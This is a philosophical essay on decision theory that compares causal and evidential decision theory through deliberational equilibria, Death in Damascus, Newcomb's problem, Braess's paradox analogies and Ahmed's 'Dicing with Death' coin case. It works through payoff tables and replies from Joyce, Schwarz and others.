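Skyrms also describes a Nice Demon, who is never wrong and rewards the agent for being predictable. She gets 1 if she chooses option 1 and the demon foresaw it, 2 if she chooses option 2 and he foresaw it, and nothing otherwise. Both options are ratifiable. If she starts with a 90% inclination towards option 1, its causal expected value is 0.9 and that of option 2 is 0.2, so she leans further towards option 1 and settles on it. She would have settled on option 2, and got twice as much, if her initial inclination towards option 1 had been below 2/3.

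EDT values the options at 1 and 2 throughout deliberation and recommends option 2. Skyrms used the example to show that Jeffrey's hope was too strong. No coherent model of deliberation in which credences change continuously can make the two theories agree at the moment of choice for every starting point.

Harper objects to Skyrms's model on similar grounds. In one two-player game, starting with equal inclinations toward the options leads the first player to a safe option worth 0.6. Harper argues that rational players would reason their way to an outcome worth 1 to her. If he is right, a theory of deliberation must also specify which starting inclinations are reasonable, but the model takes them as given.

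### What is the man supposed to do at two thirds?

The equilibrium gives Damascus a probability of two thirds, but the man must either go there or not. The three main accounts of what the equilibrium amounts to differ over whether he has chosen anything when he reaches it.

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius defended the first in 2008. He takes the equilibrium to be a mixed act, in which staying has probability 2/3 and going has probability 1/3. A person performs this act by acting while his credences about what he will do have those values, so he doesn't need a coin. Arntzenius argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. If the man simply decides to stay, he can foresee wishing that he had decided to go. If he decides on the mixed act, both cities still look equally bad to him, so he has nothing to regret yet. Arntzenius adds that an ideally rational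 person would be in equilibrium from the start, and that the steps of deliberation only help us see that an equilibrium exists.

On Joyce's account (2012), the equilibrium is a state of indecision from which you then pick an option. Deliberation produces free information about what you are going to do, and you should use all the free information that bears on your choice before choosing. Once you have, the remaining options are tied, and you may pick any of them. You may well regret your pick, but Joyce doesn't think this shows that it was irrational.

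One can also treat the equilibrium as just a set of beliefs. Skyrms sometimes does this, and his discussion of the Mean Demon gives an argument for it. Suppose the agent knows that she will do whatever looks best at the end, and also knows how she would break a tie. If she has no more evidence to come, she can work out which option she will take. But then she knows that the demon foresaw it, and the other option looks better. So no credences are consistent with everything she knows about herself. If she doesn't know how she would break a tie, the only consistent credences are 2/3 and 1/3.

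Armendt agrees with Joyce about picking but denies that an agent must reach equilibrium before causal decision theory (CDT) applies to her. His example is the Murder Lesion, which the philosopher Andy Egan put forward in 2007 as a counterexample to CDT. Mary is thinking of shooting her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing him −10 and not shooting 0. She is a good shot and doesn't expect to go through with it. But most people who shoot have a brain lesion that also ruins their aim. Egan holds that shooting is irrational and that CDT endorses it. Armendt answers that CDT endorses it only while Mary thinks she lacks the lesion. Leaning towards shooting gives her evidence that she has it, and CDT then endorses not shooting. If she then leans towards not shooting, the verdict changes again. Armendt holds that each verdict is right for the credences she has at the time, and that if something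 interrupts her deliberation, she should act on the latest verdict.

So CDT recommends no single option in such cases, which some will see as a defect. Armendt gives the same practical advice as Joyce. An equilibrium is hard to calculate when the payoffs are awkward, but anyone who sees that deliberation is heading for a tie can skip the calculation and just pick.

### Does the mixed act have the value Arntzenius gives it?

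*A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) argues that Arntzenius has miscalculated. Its main example is a game show in which the contestant may open one of two boxes, A and B. The host has put $100 in whichever box he foresaw she would not open, and she gets an extra $10 if she opens A. She is in equilibrium when her inclination towards A is 11/20. There is then a 9/20 chance that the $100 is in A and an 11/20 chance that it is in B, so opening either box is worth $55, counting the extra $10 for A. Arntzenius averages these figures and concludes that the mixed act is also worth $55.

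But suppose the host can foresee which box she will open, even when she uses a mixed act. Then she never finds the $100. She gets $10 if she opens A and nothing if she opens B, so the mixed act is worth 11/20 × $10 = $5.50.

The mistake is to treat which box the contestant opens and where the $100 is as independent. Plommer compares it to a bet about two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs. If Tom is a cat, you must bet that Tim is a dog, and if Tom is a dog, you must bet that Tim is a cat. A bet on either species is fair by itself, but you are certain to lose the package. Similarly, the value of opening A, as the contestant sees it from equilibrium, includes a 9/20 chance that the $100 is in A, but if the mixed act leads her to open A, that chance is zero.

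So the mixed act isn't ratifiable either. Once she has decided on it, she expects to get $49.50 more by opening either box for certain. Plommer proves that this holds in every case with two options and two states where neither option is ratifiable, provided that the link between what she does and which state obtains doesn't depend on how she comes to do it. The same correction applies to the Mean Demon. The man who stays with probability 2/3 loses 50 two thirds of the time and 100 otherwise, an average of 66.7, not 33.3.

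These figures also show that an added option can do harm, though whether it does depends on what the host can foresee. A contestant who is offered only box A leaves with $10. If the producers add box B, and she ends up opening the boxes with the equilibrium probabilities, she leaves with $5.50 on average. But Plommer accepts Arntzenius's calculation for a different sort of host, who can foresee only the probabilities and who places the money at random, in the right proportions, when he foresees the equilibrium. Against this host the mixed act is worth $55, so adding box B gains her $45.

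This is less of a problem for Joyce's position, because he needs the equilibrium only as a set of credences. Plommer tentatively accepts that part but rejects Joyce's further claim that every mixed act is as good as every other option at equilibrium, since against the first host the mixed act is worse than opening either box for certain. That leaves only the advice to open one box or the other. But once the contestant has decided on a box, she expects the $100 to be in the other one, so the wavering that the model was supposed to end can start again.

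### Beliefs without a choice

In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz is inclined to treat indecision as a real state of mind that eventually causes an act, with chances that match the agent's inclinations. If Death can foresee which act will result, being undecided between Damascus and Aleppo is no safer than choosing one. Indecision is also unstable, because an undecided man gives each city a 50% chance of being safe and so prefers to choose.

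He makes the problem worse by supposing that Death is right 60% of the time about firm choices and always right about people who remain undecided. A firm choice then gives the man a 40% chance of living and indecision gives him none, so it is hard to believe that the man ought to stay undecided.

The problem seems to go away if the equilibrium is only a set of beliefs, because Death then has no mental process to foresee. But Schwarz wants decision theory to connect an agent's beliefs and desires with her behaviour, not just with her beliefs about her behaviour. He thinks of it as instructions for building an ideal agent. One could add that the agent acts once she is certain what she will do, which is enough when she has a ratifiable option to settle on. In Damascus she never becomes certain, so the instructions never lead to an act. Schwarz also doesn't think that treating the equilibrium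 as a set of beliefs avoids the original difficulty, because Death might have a sister who kills anyone who ends deliberation unsure of what they will do.

Gallow replied in a comment that a defender of the model shouldn't count indecision as an option. If it were an option that always ends in death, the theory would forbid it, but the equilibrium between the two cities, which the theory requires, seems to be that same state. Schwarz agreed that indecision isn't an option, but held that any theory that allows deliberation to end in indecision must take the consequences of indecision into account. This seems right. Telling the agent to "just pick" gives her something to do but no reason to do one thing rather than another, and the instruction has to be added to the model because it doesn't follow from it.

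Schwarz then adds a third city, Homs. The god Dionysos has predicted where the agent will go. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will meet her there for a mildly unpleasant orgy. If he predicted Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in Aleppo and Damascus. Another god is waiting in Homs to torture her, whatever Dionysos predicted.

| | Foresaw Aleppo | Foresaw Damascus | Foresaw Homs |
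|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Without Homs this is Death in Damascus with low stakes, and the agent can't lose more than 1. Homs is the only ratifiable option of the three. If she supposes that she is going there, she expects the gas, and −20 is better than −25. An agent who insists on ratifiable options therefore goes to Homs, so adding that option lowers her payoff by at least 19.

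Skyrms's dynamics needn't lead her to Homs. If Dionysos is never wrong and she is equally inclined towards Aleppo and Damascus, Homs looks better than they do only when her inclination towards it is above about 66%. If she starts equally inclined towards all three cities and deliberates slowly enough, she drifts away from Homs. So requiring her choice to be ratifiable can make Homs a harmful option even when deliberation, as Skyrms models it, would have kept her away from it.

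Schwarz is undecided about the case. He can imagine defending the trip to Homs as causal decision theorists defend taking both boxes, by saying that the gas is already in place and nothing she does now will remove it. Gallow would have her go to Aleppo or Damascus, because he thinks she should choose the option that would give her the best news about how much good her choice is doing. If she goes to Homs, she will think herself 5 better off than in either of the other cities. If she goes to Aleppo, she will think herself 9 better off than in Homs, though 1 worse off than in Damascus. Gallow accepts that small changes to the payoffs can reverse his advice. If the gas lowered her payoff by 30 instead of 25, she would think herself 10 better off for going to Homs, and he would send her there.

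## Irvine and Marinoff, 1993 to 1996: is Newcomb's problem a one-person Braess paradox?

Newcomb's problem becomes a case of a harmful option if we introduce its two choices one at a time. Suppose first that the transparent box, which holds $1,000, is locked, and the predictor knows this. The agent can take only the opaque box, so he predicts that she will and puts $1,000,000 in it, which she gets. Now suppose that someone unlocks the transparent box before he makes his prediction. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) will take both boxes. If the predictor is never wrong, he foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so she gets $1,000, which is $999,000 less than she got when the transparent box was locked.

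With a predictor who is right 90% of the time about either choice, the new option lowers the expected payoff under evidential decision theory (EDT) as well:

| | Only the opaque box on offer | Both boxes also on offer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent who follows CDT | $1,000,000 | $101,000 | $899,000 |
| Agent who follows EDT | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $100,000 |

The agent who follows EDT still takes only the opaque box, but there is now a one-in-ten chance that the predictor wrongly expects her to take both. She therefore loses money by having an option she never uses. As the predictor becomes more accurate, her loss approaches zero and the causal agent's loss grows.

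The resemblance to Braess's road network is obvious. In Tittel's version, the new road is quicker for each driver whatever the others do, so everyone takes it and every journey gets longer. *On Information Controls* (2026) notes that we can also treat the road as one that already existed without the drivers knowing. Telling them about it then raises everyone's travel time from 1.5 to 2, just as building it would.

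The same is true of Newcomb's problem. If the agent believes the transparent box is locked, and the predictor knows she believes it, he will put the million in the opaque box whether or not the lock works. A causal agent would lose $999,000 by learning before the forecast that the lock is broken, and gain $1,000 by learning it afterwards.

### Irvine's argument

In 1993, A. D. Irvine argued that Newcomb's problem and Braess's paradox have an identical structure. Philosophers usually describe Newcomb's problem as a conflict between two equally defensible models of rational choice, but nobody describes Braess's paradox that way. It is just a surprising fact about equilibria. If Irvine is right about the structure, Newcomb's problem should be no harder to solve than Braess's paradox.

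Irvine linked Braess's paradox to Newcomb's problem indirectly, through Cohen and Kelly's queueing version of Braess's paradox and then the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two prisoners separately, and each can confess or stay silent. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess they serve longer than if both had stayed silent. In *Newcomb's Paradox*, a set of slides for a talk, Johnson (2025) also lists a step in which Irvine extends the dilemma to many players by way of free riding. A free rider leaves some joint effort to the others and enjoys the result anyway. Each person does better by free riding, but they all do worse if everyone does it.

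According to Irvine, all of these cases are instances of a well-known result in game theory. When players can't make binding agreements, their equilibrium is generally Pareto-inefficient, meaning another outcome would be better for at least one player and worse for nobody. The road network is a limiting case with so much traffic that we needn't treat the drivers as separate individuals. Newcomb's problem is the opposite limiting case, with a single player.

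Irvine's solution, as quoted by Johnson, is to give up the false assumption that "past observed frequency is an infallible guide to probability". The evidential argument for one-boxing does need some step from frequency to probability, in this case from the fact that 90% of earlier one-boxers found the million to the conclusion that this agent has a 90% chance of finding it if she takes one box. Without that step, the dominance argument for taking both boxes is unopposed, so there is no paradox of rationality.

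Something like this does happen on the roads. In Tittel's example, a driver who relied on the old record after the new road opened would expect an old route to take 65 minutes, but it would take 85. The record misleads her because other drivers have since changed their routes. In Newcomb's problem, however, the record comes from earlier players of the same game, and the agent would need some reason to think that the predictor is worse at forecasting her than at forecasting them.

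The word "infallible" also makes the assumption look harder to defend than it is. EDT recommends one-boxing if the agent thinks the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, so the agent could heavily discount the predictor's record and still have reason to one-box. Causal decision theorists don't need to reject the assumption either, since they can agree that the predictor is 90% accurate and still take both boxes.

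*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) also treats the predictor's accuracy as irrelevant, but it attributes the paradox to an ambiguity in how the choice and the forecast depend on each other, which one-boxers and two-boxers resolve differently. In Johnson's summary of a later version of the argument by Wolpert and Benford, the one-boxer takes as given how probable each forecast is if she makes a particular choice, and decides only how likely she is to make that choice. The two-boxer assumes that she can choose freely whatever the forecast was, so once the predictor has made his forecast, he has no control over how likely she is to take both boxes.

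This is a better diagnosis than Irvine's because it identifies something the two sides treat differently. But I doubt it resolves the problem. A causal decision theorist can grant the one-boxer's assumption about how the choice and the forecast are related, and still deny that this assumption should guide the choice.

### Marinoff's reply

The philosopher Louis Marinoff, who had commented on Irvine's paper before publication, published a reply in 1996. He argued that the links in Irvine's chain are similarities, not identities. This matters because only identities can safely be chained. If two cases have exactly the same structure as a third, they have the same structure as each other, but a case can resemble the one before it in one respect and the one after it in another.

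He found disanalogies in two places. The queueing paradox has a fine structure that separates it from both Braess's paradox and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the reduction of the Prisoner's Dilemma to a Newcomb problem, which Steven Brams had proposed in 1975 and David Lewis in 1979, is seriously flawed. He also made the stronger claim that Braess's paradox cannot solve Newcomb's problem by any route.

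The connection between roads and queues seems to me the soundest of the three. Cohen and Kelly (1990), in *A paradox of congestion in a queuing network*, looked for Braess's effect in a system of queues. Waiting times in their model don't rise linearly with the number of customers, so the two models are not identical, but the new link does harm for the same reason in both.

The queue matches Braess's own example more closely than the simplified one-unit network does. In the version that *Paradoxes and Counter-Intuitive Examples in Analysis of Queues* works through, customers end up spread over all three routes, as Braess's six vehicles do, while in the one-unit network everyone takes the new link.

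The link between queues and the Prisoner's Dilemma breaks for the same reason. Take the earlier example, with two customers arriving per minute and counters that can serve 2.5. If all the customers took the shortcut, each counter would take 1/(2.5 − 2) = 2 minutes, and the times would be:

shortcut = 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 minutes

old route = 2 + 2 = 4 minutes

So the shortcut is quicker only while fewer than half of the customers use it, which means a customer has to think about what the others will do. A prisoner in the Prisoner's Dilemma who cares only about his sentence doesn't, because confessing is better whatever the other prisoner does. I don't know whether this is the fine structure that Marinoff had in mind, but it shows that the queue isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma.

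Irvine could have left the queue out. Suppose that only two people drive in Tittel's network, and that a narrow road takes 20 minutes for every driver on it, while a wide road takes 45 as before. Each driver has her own old route, and each can choose the new one instead. The entries are the first driver's travel times:

| | The other keeps to her old route | The other takes the new route |
|---|---|---|
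| Keep to the old route | 65 | 85 |
| Take the new route | 60 | 80 |

This is exactly a Prisoner's Dilemma. The new route saves a driver five minutes whatever the other driver does, but if both take it they need 80 minutes instead of 65. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) says more cautiously that Braess's paradox is similar in structure to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both have an inefficient equilibrium. That wording is right for the whole family of networks, since some of them are Prisoner's Dilemmas and others, including Braess's own, are not.

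### Is the other prisoner a predictor?

The remaining link is between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, gives both the same payoffs. Each of two players can take $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 if the other player doesn't take his own $1,000. The payoff table is the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the other player's choice in place of the prediction.

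But in a Newcomb problem, the payoffs must be right and the agent's choice must also be evidence about which state obtains. If two strangers who know nothing about each other face this table, neither player's choice is evidence about the other's. P(K | X) equals P(K) for every option, so EDT and CDT give the same values and both recommend taking the $1,000. The theories disagree only if the players think alike. If they make the same choice 90% of the time, whichever choice it is, EDT values leaving the $1,000 at $900,000 and taking it at $101,000, as it does with a 90% predictor.

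Lewis thought of the Prisoner's Dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. This is correct if each prisoner's choice predicts the other's well enough, which with these payoffs means that their choices match slightly more than half the time. Marinoff's objection works against the claim that every Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem, but I don't think it applies to Lewis's point about prisoners who resemble each other. According to Slezak, Simon Burgess also rejects the comparison, although he accepts that the prisoners' choices would have a common cause if they had agreed beforehand to cooperate and kept the agreement.

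Slezak goes further than Lewis. He considers prisoners who are exact duplicates and concludes that Newcomb's problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma against oneself. The predictor mirrors the agent's decision while hiding from her that she is playing against it. To choose, she has to work out what the predictor expects, but that depends on the choice she is trying to make. Slezak infers that the problem is incoherent and has no right answer.

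The inference is too quick because it depends on a predictor with supernatural powers, which the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers doesn't require. A friend who predicts our choices correctly 60% of the time would be enough to produce that disagreement, and the idea of such a friend is coherent. The circle is also not always vicious. It is vicious in Death in Damascus, but in Newcomb's problem an agent who follows causal decision theory settles on taking both boxes wherever her deliberation starts.

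### How many players?

The single player is the oddest part of Irvine's argument. In a Braess network with only one player, that player would be a dispatcher who directs all the traffic and wants to keep the average travel time down. Opening the new link can't hurt her, because if using it would slow the traffic, she leaves it empty and the average stays at 1.5. In any one-player game, an equilibrium is an outcome that the player can't improve on, so it can't be inefficient.

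Newcomb's problem has an inefficient equilibrium only if we count the predictor as a player. Suppose he wants only to be right. The agent does better by taking both boxes whatever the predictor forecasts, and his best reply is to forecast that she will, so the only equilibrium is for her to take both boxes and for him to predict it. If he forecast one box and she took one box, she would be $999,000 better off and he would be just as happy. Irvine's diagnosis of Pareto-inefficiency therefore holds up, but only for this two-player game.

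It is also unclear whether the general result covers Newcomb's problem. Cohen and Kelly state it for games with smooth payoff functions, which roughly means that a small change in what a player does changes the payoffs only slightly. Traffic meets this condition because a planner can move 1% of it to another road, but an agent choosing between one box and two can't make a small change. Games with a few separate options often have efficient equilibria, as when two people approaching each other on a narrow path both keep to the left.

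Still, the idea of a single player is partly right. An ordinary driver can reasonably take the traffic as given, because one car makes no noticeable difference to it. CDT tells the agent in Newcomb's problem to treat the forecast in the same way, even though the predictor is responding to her alone.

### Would an identical structure solve anything?

Even if Irvine had been right that the two problems have identical structures, it wouldn't follow that Newcomb's problem is easy. It is easy to say what a driver should do in Braess's network because we assume that her choice gives her no evidence about what thousands of other drivers will choose. We can drop that assumption without changing the road network.

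Say the drivers in Tittel's example all reason in much the same way, and one of them is 90% confident that the others will do whatever she does. With the travel times given earlier for that example, EDT calculates:

expected time by an old route = 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 85 = 67 minutes

expected time by the new route = 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76 minutes

Under EDT, she should keep to the old route if she is more than 75% confident that the other drivers will choose as she does, which she is. Under CDT, she should take the new one, which is about 25 minutes quicker if the others stay put and 5 minutes quicker if they switch too. Defenders of EDT will say that drivers who think like her get home sooner if they stay on the old roads, and defenders of CDT will say that her choice can't change the traffic.

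The dispute about Newcomb's problem also arises on a road network, where Irvine thought there was no such dispute. If the two cases are the same, we could just as well conclude that Braess's paradox is harder than it looks as that Newcomb's problem is solved. I think Marinoff was right that Braess's paradox can't solve Newcomb's problem, and he would be right even if every step in Irvine's argument had held.

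### A toll road for one driver

Some other one-person case may still have Braess's structure. To test the analogy, we can construct one directly from Braess's travel times. The case is our own invention and comes from neither Irvine nor Marinoff.

A single driver has to get from the start to the finish, going either Left through town A or Right through town B. The roads are empty, but she has to pay a toll. A predictor forecasts her route, then sets each route's toll at what that route would cost in the one-unit network if all the traffic took the forecast route. If he forecast Left, for example, the toll for Left is 2, with 1 for a full narrow link and 1 for a wide link. The toll for Right is 1, because its narrow link would be empty.

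We will add the option Through, which uses both narrow links and the free link between the towns. We set its toll 0.1 lower than Braess's costs would give, so that it never merely ties with the others.

| | He forecast Left | He forecast Right | He forecast Through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Right | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Through | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Through has the lowest toll in every column, so it strictly dominates Left and Right. A driver who follows CDT therefore chooses Through, whatever they think the forecast was.

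Whether it harms her depends on how the predictor works. Suppose he can detect her inclinations at the end of her deliberation, before she sets off, but has no other evidence of which way she will go. He picks his forecast at random, with probabilities equal to her inclinations. If she is 30% inclined to go Left, there is a 30% chance that he forecasts Left, whether or not she then goes Left.

Without the Through option, this is a mild version of Death in Damascus. Her deliberation settles when she is equally inclined to Left and Right. Each then has an expected toll of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so she can pick either, and she pays 1.5 on average.

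When Through is available, deliberation makes her certain to take it. The predictor is certain to forecast this, and she pays 1.9. That is 0.4 more than she would pay if Through were unavailable, even though Through is the cheapest route in every state.

### Deliberation as traffic

We can follow this with Nash's rule from Skyrms's model, which shifts an agent's inclinations towards the options that beat the current average. Let t be her inclination to Through, and let the rest be divided equally between Left and Right. Then:

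expected toll for Left or Right = 1.5 + 0.5t

expected toll for Through = 0.9 + t

Apart from the discount of 0.1, these formulas are the same as those for the old and new routes in the one-unit road network, with the driver's inclination replacing the share of traffic on the new link. All the tolls rise as she becomes more inclined to take Through, just as every journey in the road network gets slower as more drivers use the new link.

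She starts with an even split between Left and Right and an inclination of zero to Through, which has just been added to the menu. Set the pace constant k to 1. The average toll is 1.5 and Through costs 0.9, so Through beats the average by 0.6. Left and Right don't beat it at all. The new inclination to Through is (0 + 0.6)/(1 + 0.6) = 0.375. Further steps give:

| Step | Inclination to Through | Toll for Left or Right | Toll for Through | Average toll |
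|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 1.688 | 1.275 | 1.533 |
| 2 | 0.503 | 1.752 | 1.403 | 1.576 |
| 3 | 0.576 | 1.788 | 1.476 | 1.608 |
| 10 | 0.761 | 1.881 | 1.661 | 1.714 |
| Limit | 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The last column shows her average toll if she stopped deliberating at that step and took each route with probability equal to her inclination towards it. This average rises from row to row, although each step moves her towards an option that is cheaper than the average. She approaches the limit slowly because Through's advantage over the other routes shrinks from 0.6 to 0.1. After a hundred steps, her inclination towards Through is about 0.94 and the average toll is about 1.85.

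If she deliberated in smaller steps, the average would first fall very slightly, to 1.495 when her inclination to Through is 0.1. That is the best she could do with these options and this predictor. But she can't stop there, because Through still looks better than the average, so the rule increases her inclination to it further.

Under the replicator rule, an inclination of zero stays at zero, so from the same starting point the driver never considers Through and keeps paying 1.5. If she starts with any inclination to take Through, she ends up taking it under this rule too.

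So a one-person Braess paradox is possible without queues or the prisoner's dilemma. The formulas match exactly, which Irvine's chain of comparisons could not achieve. But the case is not Newcomb's problem, because it violates Neal's condition that, given her choice, the agent's knowledge of herself should not affect her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. If she is certain to take Through, the predictor is certain to be right, and if she is equally inclined to Left and Right, he is right only half the time.

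This also affects what EDT recommends. If the driver knows her inclinations, she already has all the evidence that bears on the forecast, and going Left or Right adds none. EDT and CDT then assign the same values, so an agent who follows EDT also takes Through and pays 1.9. In Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, by contrast, the added option harms only the agent who follows CDT.

### If the predictor foresees the route itself

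The result changes if the predictor always foresees the route the driver finally takes, however she comes to take it, and everything else stays the same. Without Through she pays 2, because he forecasts the route she will use even if she is undecided until the last moment. With Through available, she takes it and pays 1.9. Adding Through, which raised her payment by 0.4 before, now lowers it by 0.1.

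| | Without Through | With Through | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast follows her inclinations | 1.5 | 1.9 | She pays 0.4 more |
| The forecast follows her final act | 2 | 1.9 | She pays 0.1 less |

To mix the two cases, suppose the predictor foresees her final act with probability a and otherwise knows only her inclinations. Without Through she pays 2a + 1.5(1 − a) = 1.5 + 0.5a on average, and with it she pays 1.9. The option therefore harms her when a is below 0.8 and helps her when a is above 0.8. In this game, a more powerful predictor makes the added option less harmful, the reverse of what happens to a causal agent in Newcomb's problem.

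The toll driver benefits from being hard to predict. When two routes are equally attractive, a predictor who goes by her inclinations is wrong half the time, and each mistake saves her 1. Adding an option that is better in every state ends her indecision, so he stops making mistakes. She would have no such advantage to lose against a predictor who foresees her final act. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who is offered only the opaque box is completely predictable and does well because of it. When she can also take the transparent box, she loses because the predictor now foresees her taking both boxes, which he penalises.

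The driver could therefore rationally pay up to 0.4 to have the link closed if the predictor bases its forecast on her inclinations and hasn't read them yet. With the other predictor, she should pay up to 0.1 to keep it open. Once either predictor has forecast Through, closing the link would raise her toll from 1.9 to 2.

### A coin between Left and Right

Finally, suppose the predictor foresees the driver's decision, and she can decide to toss a coin between Left and Right. He foresees that she will toss it but not how it will land, so he forecasts one of those two routes. The toll for the route she takes is then equally likely to be 2 or 1, so the expected toll is 1.5.

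EDT recommends the coin. An agent who follows EDT expects to pay 2 if she takes Left or Right outright, 1.9 if she takes Through, and 1.5 if she uses the coin. So when the coin is available, adding Through does her no harm, because she pays 1.5 on average with or without Through.

CDT compares the options separately for each forecast:

| | He forecast Left | He forecast Right | He forecast Through |
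|---|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Take Through | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Through beats the coin by 0.6 in the first two columns and by 0.1 in the third, so an agent who follows CDT takes it without knowing what the predictor forecast. The predictor foresaw that she would, and she loses 1.9.

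## Dicing with Death, 2014: a helpful extra option that causal theory declines

In the toll-road case, an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) rejects the coin because another option beats it whatever the predictor has forecast. Arif Ahmed's 2014 article "Dicing with Death" describes a case in which no option beats the coin in every state, and tossing it would save the agent's life half the time. A CDT agent still rejects it, which the article presents as a counterexample to CDT.

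### The merchant's coin

Ahmed adds an option to Death in Damascus, in which the traveller dies if she is in the city that Death forecast. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, presents this option as a fair coin that a merchant offers her for a small fee. If she buys it, she goes to Aleppo on heads and stays in Damascus on tails. Death has foreseen whether she will buy the coin but can't foresee how it will land.

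Let survival be worth 10, death 0, and the fee f:

| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the coin | −f | 10 − f | 10 − f | −f |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the coin. If Death is never wrong about travellers who don't use the coin, each city is worth 0 given that she chooses it, and the coin is worth 5 − f, so she should pay any fee below 5. If he is right only 90% of the time, each city is worth 1 and she should pay any fee below 4. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) gives the same recommendation in a formal model where Death may also toss a coin. His coin makes no difference to her, because hers sends her to the city where he isn't half the time, whichever city he is in.

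For CDT we need her present credence that Death is in Damascus. Call it p. Then:

U(Aleppo) = 10p

U(Damascus) = 10(1 − p)

U(coin) = 5 − f

The coin's value doesn't depend on p, because the way it lands has nothing to do with where Death is. The rest of the argument is short:

1. The values of the two cities add up to 10, whatever p is.
2. At least one of them is therefore worth 5 or more.
3. The coin is worth less than 5, so at least one city always looks better.

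Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, assign dollar values to the case. The traveller values her life at $1,000, and the coin costs $1. Under CDT, the coin is worth $499 and at least one of the cities is worth $500 or more, so she doesn't buy the coin, and she dies. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even a committed defender of CDT would really refuse it.

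An agent who follows CDT ends up where she would have been without the coin, so having the option doesn't harm her. But she misses a gain that an agent who follows EDT would get.

### Why CDT gives no credit for being unpredictable

CDT uses the same credence about Death's location for all three options, so the coin's value is just the average of the other two, less the fee:

U(coin) = ½U(Aleppo) + ½U(Damascus) − f

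An average can't be higher than the larger of the numbers that go into it. A biased coin would be no better, since it would only change the weights. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, makes the same point about ordinary expected value. If one option is better, an agent should take it. If she is indifferent, she may toss a coin, but she never has a reason to prefer tossing it.

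EDT avoids this because it evaluates each option by where Death is likely to be given that option, so flipping the coin can have a higher expected value than choosing either city.

So in a sense CDT treats the traveller as unpredictable whatever she does. Its figure of 10p is what a trip to Aleppo would be worth to someone whose destination had no connection with Death's forecast. Buying the coin would break that connection, but CDT already values the trip as though it were broken, so it gives her no reason to pay for the coin.

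The coin has to be unpredictable to Death in particular. Zollman notes that the traveller gains nothing from her own uncertainty, and would do just as well by going to Aleppo for certain if Death couldn't foresee it. Soares and Levinstein distinguish a truly random coin from a pseudo-random one, whose result she can't predict but Death can. If she finds the cities tied and lets some quirk of her mind decide, she is using a pseudo-random coin, so Death will be in the city she chooses.

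Death must also be unable to foresee what she decides after the toss. Suppose the coin lands heads and she now has to decide whether to obey it. If Death could foresee that decision too, he would be in Aleppo, and, as Zollman points out, she would then want another coin.

### Joyce's reply

James Joyce answered Ahmed in 2018, and Ahmed quotes the reply in a later paper, *Frustration and Delay*. Joyce considers the traveller at the deliberational equilibrium, where she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. For both Aleppo and Damascus, she is 50% confident that going there is certain to save her and 50% confident that it is certain to kill her. She is fully confident that the coin gives her a 50% chance of survival. All three options therefore offer her the same estimated chance, and buying the coin would be "paying for what you already take yourself to have".

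Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, defends a similar view. Compared with going to Aleppo, using the coin lowers her chance of dying from 100% to 50% if Death has written down Aleppo, and raises it from 0% to 50% if he has written down Damascus. At the equilibrium, the coin is as likely to make her position worse as better. Solomon adds that disliking risk gives her no reason to prefer the coin, because all three options have the same best and worst outcomes with the same probabilities. Solomon ignores the fee and assumes that Death can't foresee whether she will use the coin, but the argument doesn't depend on either simplification.

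The coin would attract someone who prefers known chances to unknown ones, a preference Joyce sets aside. Zollman describes a rule by which agents who can't settle on a single credence rank each option by its lowest expected value across the range they consider reasonable. Suppose the traveller can say only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Each city is then worth 3 at worst and the coin always 5 − f, so she would pay anything below 2 for it. But this doesn't vindicate Ahmed's intuition, because she would pay as much if Death had made no forecast and she merely had poor information about where he was. And once the coin came up heads, she would face a trip to Aleppo worth 3 at worst and would wish she could toss again.

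Joyce is right about each city on its own, but the traveller also knows that she will go to one of them and that Death has foreseen which. Without the coin, she gives Aleppo a 50% chance of being safe, Damascus a 50% chance of being safe, and herself no chance of going to the safe one. It is odd to tell her that she already has what the merchant is selling. A causal decision theorist can reply that her chance of going to the safe city is only a forecast of her own behaviour and shouldn't guide her choice. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already accept CDT.

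### Schwarz's reply

In 2017 Wolfgang Schwarz responded in a blog post, also called *Dicing with death*. He points out that Ahmed's case depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. When an agent who follows CDT ends up undecided between the cities, something other than reasoning has to break the tie. Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee how the tie breaks but can't foresee the coin. Schwarz works out the average payoffs for every combination:

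| What Death can foresee | Agent who follows CDT and stays undecided | Agent who follows EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 5 | 5 − f |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − f |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

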